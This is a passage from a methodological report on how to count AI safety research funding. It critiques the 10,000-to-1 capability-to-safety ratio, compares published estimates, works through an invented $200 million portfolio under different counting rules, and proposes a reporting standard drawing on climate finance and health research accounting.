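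The EA Crux Project also credits Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, with the claim that capability investment exceeds safety investment by 10,000 to 1. No calculation by Russell seems to be available. The same page compares more than $100 billion of company spending on advanced AI with the $10 million of public spending on safety research, and $100 billion divided by $10 million is 10,000.

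If that is where the ratio came from, it compares private spending on capabilities with public spending on safety and leaves out private spending on safety. The wiki's own estimates for companies, philanthropy, government and academia total $700 million to $1.25 billion a year. Using that range would lower the ratio to between about 80 and 140 to 1, which is still very large but about a hundredth of the ratio in circulation.

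### The estimates in one table

"Award data" here means records or announcements of individual grants. Amounts are in US dollars unless marked.

| Source | Amount and year | What it counts | Government money | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Centre for Effective Altruism (Farquhar) | $6.6m, 2016; $10.5m forecast, 2017 | Organizations trying to reduce risk from superintelligence | No separate count | Budgets, with guesses for companies |
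| 80,000 Hours | $40m, 2019 | Effective altruism donations for risks from AI | None | Award data and a guess |
| Ord | $10m–50m, 2020 | Work on reducing AI risk | Unclear | Author's estimate |
| Overview updated in January 2025 | $111.2m, 2024 | Grants for reducing risks from advanced AI | $10m, partly philanthropic | Mostly award data |
| New Market Pitch | $369m, 2024; $626m, 2025 | Investment in AI safety companies | Unclear | List of deals |
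| *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* | About $550m, 2025 | Private grants for AI safety, broadly understood | None | Award data and funders' statements |
| Air Street Press | $133m, 2025 | Spending by 11 US safety organizations | No separate count | Planned spending |
| EA Crux Project | $100m–200m, 2025 | Government standards, evaluation and military work | All | Assertion |
| EA Crux Project | $100m, "current" | Safety work at NSF, NIST and DARPA | All | Assertion |
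| EA Crux Project | About $10m, no clear year | Public-sector safety research, undefined | All | Assertion |
| Center for AI Policy | Up to $10m, 2024–25 | The US safety institute | All | Announced budget |
| veda.ng | About $15m, 2026 | The US testing center | All | Budget and a loan |
| veda.ng | About £50m a year | The UK institute | All | Think-tank estimate |
| veda.ng | €46.5m, 2024 | Setting up the EU's AI Office | All | Budget |
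| veda.ng | ₹204.6m, total | India's "Safe & Trusted AI" work | All | Budget ceiling |
| OMFIF | C$50m, pledged in 2024 | Canada's institute | All | Announcement |
| Federation of American Scientists | 10–15% of AI money, 2018–2022 | Trustworthy AI in NSF computing awards | All | Award data, read by hand |
| CSIS | $3.3bn, 2025 | All US government AI research | All | Budgets |

### Narrow numerators and broad totals

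A common error is to divide a narrow safety figure by a broad AI total and call the result the share of AI research that goes to safety. NSF's safety program, at about $10 million a year, is 0.3% of the $3.3 billion, but that compares one program at one agency with the AI research of every agency. The program is 2% of the $494 million that Granted AI gives for NSF's core AI research. Adding relevant awards from NSF's general programs and using a broad definition raises the share to roughly the 10 to 15% found in the computing sample. The years don't match exactly, but that can't explain a more than thirtyfold difference.

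Counting only work on loss of control is fine if the question is what fraction of all federal AI research deals with it, and the $3.3 billion would then be a reasonable denominator. But the numerator would have to include such work at every agency in that total, and no published estimate does.

Comparisons with private spending have a similar problem. Air Street Press notes that the 11 safety organizations spend less in a year than leading AI companies spend in a day. This comparison counts everything the companies buy but leaves their own safety teams out of the safety total. The EA Crux Project estimates that the companies spend $400 million to $700 million a year on those teams. Even half that amount would be more than the 11 organizations spend combined.

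## One portfolio counted under different rules

In this invented example, a government commits $200 million in one year to seven items, each of which someone has described as AI safety research. The table counts them in four ways, in millions of dollars, to show how much the total can depend on the counting rules.

| Item | Amount | Narrow | Middle | Broad, full amounts and compute | Every label accepted |
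|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment grants | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Robustness grants | 20 | 0 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Fairness and privacy grants | 20 | 0 | 0 | 20 | 20 |
| Institute with trustworthiness as one of four equal aims | 20 | 0 | 5 | 20 | 20 |
| Testing body, half of it research | 10 | 0 | 5 | 10 | 10 |
| Donated compute at list price | 20 | 0 | 0 | 20 | 20 |
| General AI program renamed "trustworthy" | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 100 |
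| **Total** | **200** | **10** | **40** | **100** | **200** |

The narrow total includes only the alignment grants, on the assumption that nothing else in the portfolio is aimed at severe risks. The middle total adds the robustness grants, a quarter of the institute's money, and half of the testing body's. Both totals leave out the compute because they count only cash.

Broadening the definition adds only the $20 million for fairness and privacy, which raises the total from $40 million to $60 million. The other $40 million, which brings the total to $100 million, comes from counting the institute and the testing body in full and adding the compute. Someone who saw only the two totals and their definitions might think that the government spent $60 million on fairness and privacy, three times the real amount.

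The $200 million total is wrong under every definition, because the renamed program still funds the same general AI research.

### Changing one rule at a time

To find out how much each decision matters, an analyst can start from the middle total of $40 million and change one rule at a time.

| Change | Added, $ million | New total, $ million |
|---|---|---|
| Count fairness and privacy | 20 | 60 |
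| Count the whole institute | 15 | 55 |
| Count the whole testing body | 5 | 45 |
| Count the compute at list price | 20 | 60 |
| Count the renamed program | 100 | 140 |
| All five changes | 160 | 200 |

Each addition is the item's amount multiplied by the change in the share that counts. For the institute, that is $20 million × (1 − 0.25), or $15 million.

The renamed program accounts for $100 million of the $160 million, so its classification affects the total most. It should also be easier to classify than some of the smaller items. Award records and old calls for proposals can often show whether a program changed its research, whereas reading more abstracts won't settle whether fairness belongs in a definition of safety. An analyst with a spare week should use it to investigate the program, since counting all of the institute's funding instead of none would change the total by only $20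 million.

Counting the program as zero is an estimate. If the analyst read 60 randomly chosen awards from the program and found no safety research, the true share could still be as high as about 6% by the Wilson formula used earlier, or $6 million if the awards were of similar size.

The five additions are independent because each rule affects a different item. In a real portfolio, more than one rule may affect the same item. If one of the institute's other aims were privacy, broadening the definition would add $25 million instead of $20 million, and counting the rest of the institute would then add only $10 million. The five additions would still total $160 million, but the amount credited to each rule would depend on the order in which the rules were applied.

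### Why another portfolio would differ

Suppose a second government also has a $200 million portfolio, but no renamed program and $120 million in institutes instead of $20 million. The other items are the same. Its middle total is $65 million. The rule for mixed-purpose awards matters most for this government, because counting the institutes in full adds $90 million, twice as much as the other changes combined.

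Climate finance provides a real example in which the largest effect comes from how analysts value the money. Rich countries reported $136.7 billion of climate finance for developing countries in 2024. Kowalzig, Cherry-Virdee and colleagues (2026), in *Climate Finance Short-Changed, 2026 Update*, a study for the charity Oxfam, put the value of the countries' own effort at $32.5 billion to $44.5 billion. Most of the difference comes from loans. Official figures usually count a loan at its full value, while the study counts only the part that the lender in effect gives away:

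grant equivalent = loan − present value of expected repayments

If the expected repayments on a $100 million loan are worth $75 million today, the study counts $25 million. It also reduces the amounts for projects that are only partly about climate, but this has a smaller effect.

The gap shows that a change of rule can affect parts of a portfolio very differently. The study's estimate was at most 64% of the reported amount for finance that countries gave directly, and at most 22% for finance through development banks, which make fewer grants and lend on less generous terms. The gap doesn't mean that the official figures are mistaken, because Oxfam campaigns for more climate aid and the study measures something different from the official total.

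A safety portfolio made up mostly of donated compute would be similarly sensitive to the choice between list price and the provider's cost.

### A reporting standard

A published total should come with seven things.

1. **A definition with exclusions.** Policy Cures Research's *Neglected Disease R&D Scope* (2023) is a useful model. It sets out which research on neglected diseases the organization's funding survey includes, excludes or includes only in part. For the invented portfolio, the middle definition should say outright that it excludes fairness and privacy.

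2. **A list of awards.** Each entry needs an amount, a funder, a label and the share counted. The list should also state what is missing. UKRI, for example, warns that its own databank doesn't yet cover all of its spending.

3. **The counting rule.** This covers both the treatment of mixed-purpose awards and the stage at which money counts. Policy Cures Research's *Introduction to the G-FINDER project* says that its survey counts only money that has already reached the recipient, so nobody needs to guess whether a pledge is included.

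4. **Error rates.** These should include precision and recall by number of awards and by dollars, with intervals.

5. **Cash and in-kind support in separate columns.** Policy Cures Research leaves out in-kind support because it is hard to value. For AI safety, that would hide a lot of compute, so it is better to report the hours and value them separately.

6. **Low, central and high totals.** The definition should stay the same across all three.

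7. **The same rules for every year.** If a rule changes, the analyst should recalculate the earlier years.

Health research funders in the UK already count their spending under explicit rules. The UK Clinical Research Collaboration's *UK Health Research Analysis 2022* (2023) covers 22,728 awards in the UK, worth £4.17 billion in 2022. It separates £2.79 billion for research projects from £1.38 billion for support such as buildings and training. Its definition of health research excludes work with only an implied or distant benefit to health, such as some research on climate change. It also excludes health services that don't try to produce new knowledge, because otherwise the total would include the whole National Health Service budget.

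In the public data, each funder of a shared award reports only its own contribution, and tallies of AI safety research need the same rule. *CIFAR commits $1M to global AI safety initiative* (Brooks, 2026) describes four projects funded through the Canadian AI Safety Institute's research program that also belong to the UK-led Alignment Project. Canadian and UK tallies could both include these projects, so anyone adding the two would need to match the awards first to avoid double counting.

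Publishing the components also lets readers check the arithmetic. One table in the UK analysis gives the 2022 total as £4.06 billion, but its components add up to £4.17 billion, the figure given in the text.

#### Error rates need more than an accuracy score

Borst and Wencker (2022), in *Using Text Classification with a Bayesian Correction for Estimating Overreporting*, trained a classifier to find aid projects reported as more relevant to climate adaptation than they were. The classifier was right about 90% of the time. After correcting for its errors, they estimated overreporting at 32%, with a plausible range of 20 to 48%, which is much wider than the accuracy score alone would suggest.

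Labeling errors distort results most when they all go in the same direction. *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) warns that these errors can bias results even when accuracy and agreement are high. For example, a model might tag awards as safety research because they contain standard wording about trustworthy AI.

An analyst who can't measure a model's errors can instead read a random sample by hand. *Calibrate-Extrapolate* (2024) points out that this is enough for an unbiased estimate of a category's share.

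#### How to set the low and high totals

To estimate a range for the invented portfolio's total, the analyst should choose a definition first and then vary only the uncertain amounts. A range of $10 million to $200 million would be unhelpful because it mixes uncertainty about the facts with disagreement about the definition.

For the middle definition, the alignment and robustness grants are assumed to be certain. The institute's safety work could plausibly cost $3 million to $8 million, the testing body's research $3 million to $7 million, and any safety research in the renamed program up to $6 million.

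| Middle definition, cash only | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment and robustness grants | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| Institute | 3 | 5 | 8 |
| Testing body | 3 | 5 | 7 |
| Renamed program | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| **Total, $ million** | **36** | **40** | **51** |

The high total is cautious because the three uncertain amounts are unlikely to all be at their maximum. The analyst would report compute next to this table and give the narrow total of $10 million and the broad cash total of $60 million as alternatives.

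Readers may also want to try their own rules. ONE Campaign's *The Climate Finance Files Methodology* describes a chart with sliders that set how much of each type of project to count. The campaign's default for projects with a secondary climate aim is 40%, which it calls "quite arbitrary". A tally of safety research could likewise let readers choose how much of each mixed-purpose award to count.

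#### Keeping years comparable

If the analyst left donated compute out of the first year's total but included it in the second year's, the hypothetical portfolio would appear to grow by 50%, from $40 million to $60 million, even though support had not changed.

A change in the list of funders can have the same effect. The UK health analysis began with 12 funders and had data from 152 by 2022, so it also reports the original 12 separately. Between 2018 and 2022, support for areas such as buildings and training fell by £133 million after inflation across all funders, but by £177 million among the original 12. Adding funders may have made the cut look smaller. Policy Cures Research's *G-FINDER 2024 Introduction* (2025) describes a similar adjustment, which compares only funders that answered the survey consistently.

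Saying what did not change also helps. When NIH published its fiscal 2025 figures, it listed 16 new categories and said it had renamed none of the existing ones. Readers could therefore rule out renaming as the cause of a sudden rise.

### A checklist for judging someone else's figure

Each sign in the table is a reason to look further, since some have innocent explanations.

| Sign | Possible fault | What to check |
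|---|---|---|
| The definition lists no exclusions | The analyst decided borderline cases one by one | Whether fairness, privacy and security count |
| Round totals with no list of awards | Someone guessed the amounts | The awards or budget lines behind each number |
| The total equals an institute's whole budget | Other aims, administration or routine testing count as safety research | The share that pays for safety research |
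| Every mixed award has the same percentage | The percentage is arbitrary | A sample of full proposals |
| Similar projects have different percentages | Officials applied the rule inconsistently | The written rule, and who applied it |
| The only error measure is accuracy or agreement | A rare category contains many false matches | Precision and recall on a random sample |
| "Up to", "pledged" or "plans to" appears next to "awarded" | The total mixes promises with commitments or payments | The stage of each amount |
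| Compute has a dollar value but no hours | The value may be a list price, or include unused credits | Hours used, type of chip and price per hour |
| Several funders announce the same project | The total counts some money twice | Award numbers and each funder's contribution |
| The total jumps when a program gets a new name | The label changed but the research didn't | Awards from before and after |
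| Past totals rise when a target is due | Officials changed the rules afterward | The figures as first published |
| The safety figure covers one agency and the AI figure covers many | The percentage is too low | Whether both cover the same agencies and years |

Several of these faults appeared together in the EU's climate budget. The European Court of Auditors found that the European Commission had combined planned, committed and spent amounts in one total. For one social fund, the Commission also included money from national governments, which overstated the EU's own climate spending by €1.5 billion, or 38%.

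A small sample can be enough to show that a label is wrong. The Commission counted 40% of the money for a group of rural development measures as climate spending. The auditors looked at 17 projects under one of these measures and found that ten were for local roads and only two had a link to climate action.

Auditors later found more weak labels in the EU's pandemic recovery fund. Abnett reported for Reuters that countries had described €275 billion of investments as helping to meet green goals, and the auditors thought that was at least €34.5 billion too much. One of the doubtful items was an IT system for a water supply.

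Footnotes are a good place to check whether a total mixes planned donations with grants. The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* takes one funder's planned donations for 2026 from a job posting, while other entries come from lists of grants. It gives the basis for each amount, so readers can add up only the grants.

A reader without time for the whole checklist should start with the largest items, such as the renamed program in the invented portfolio.
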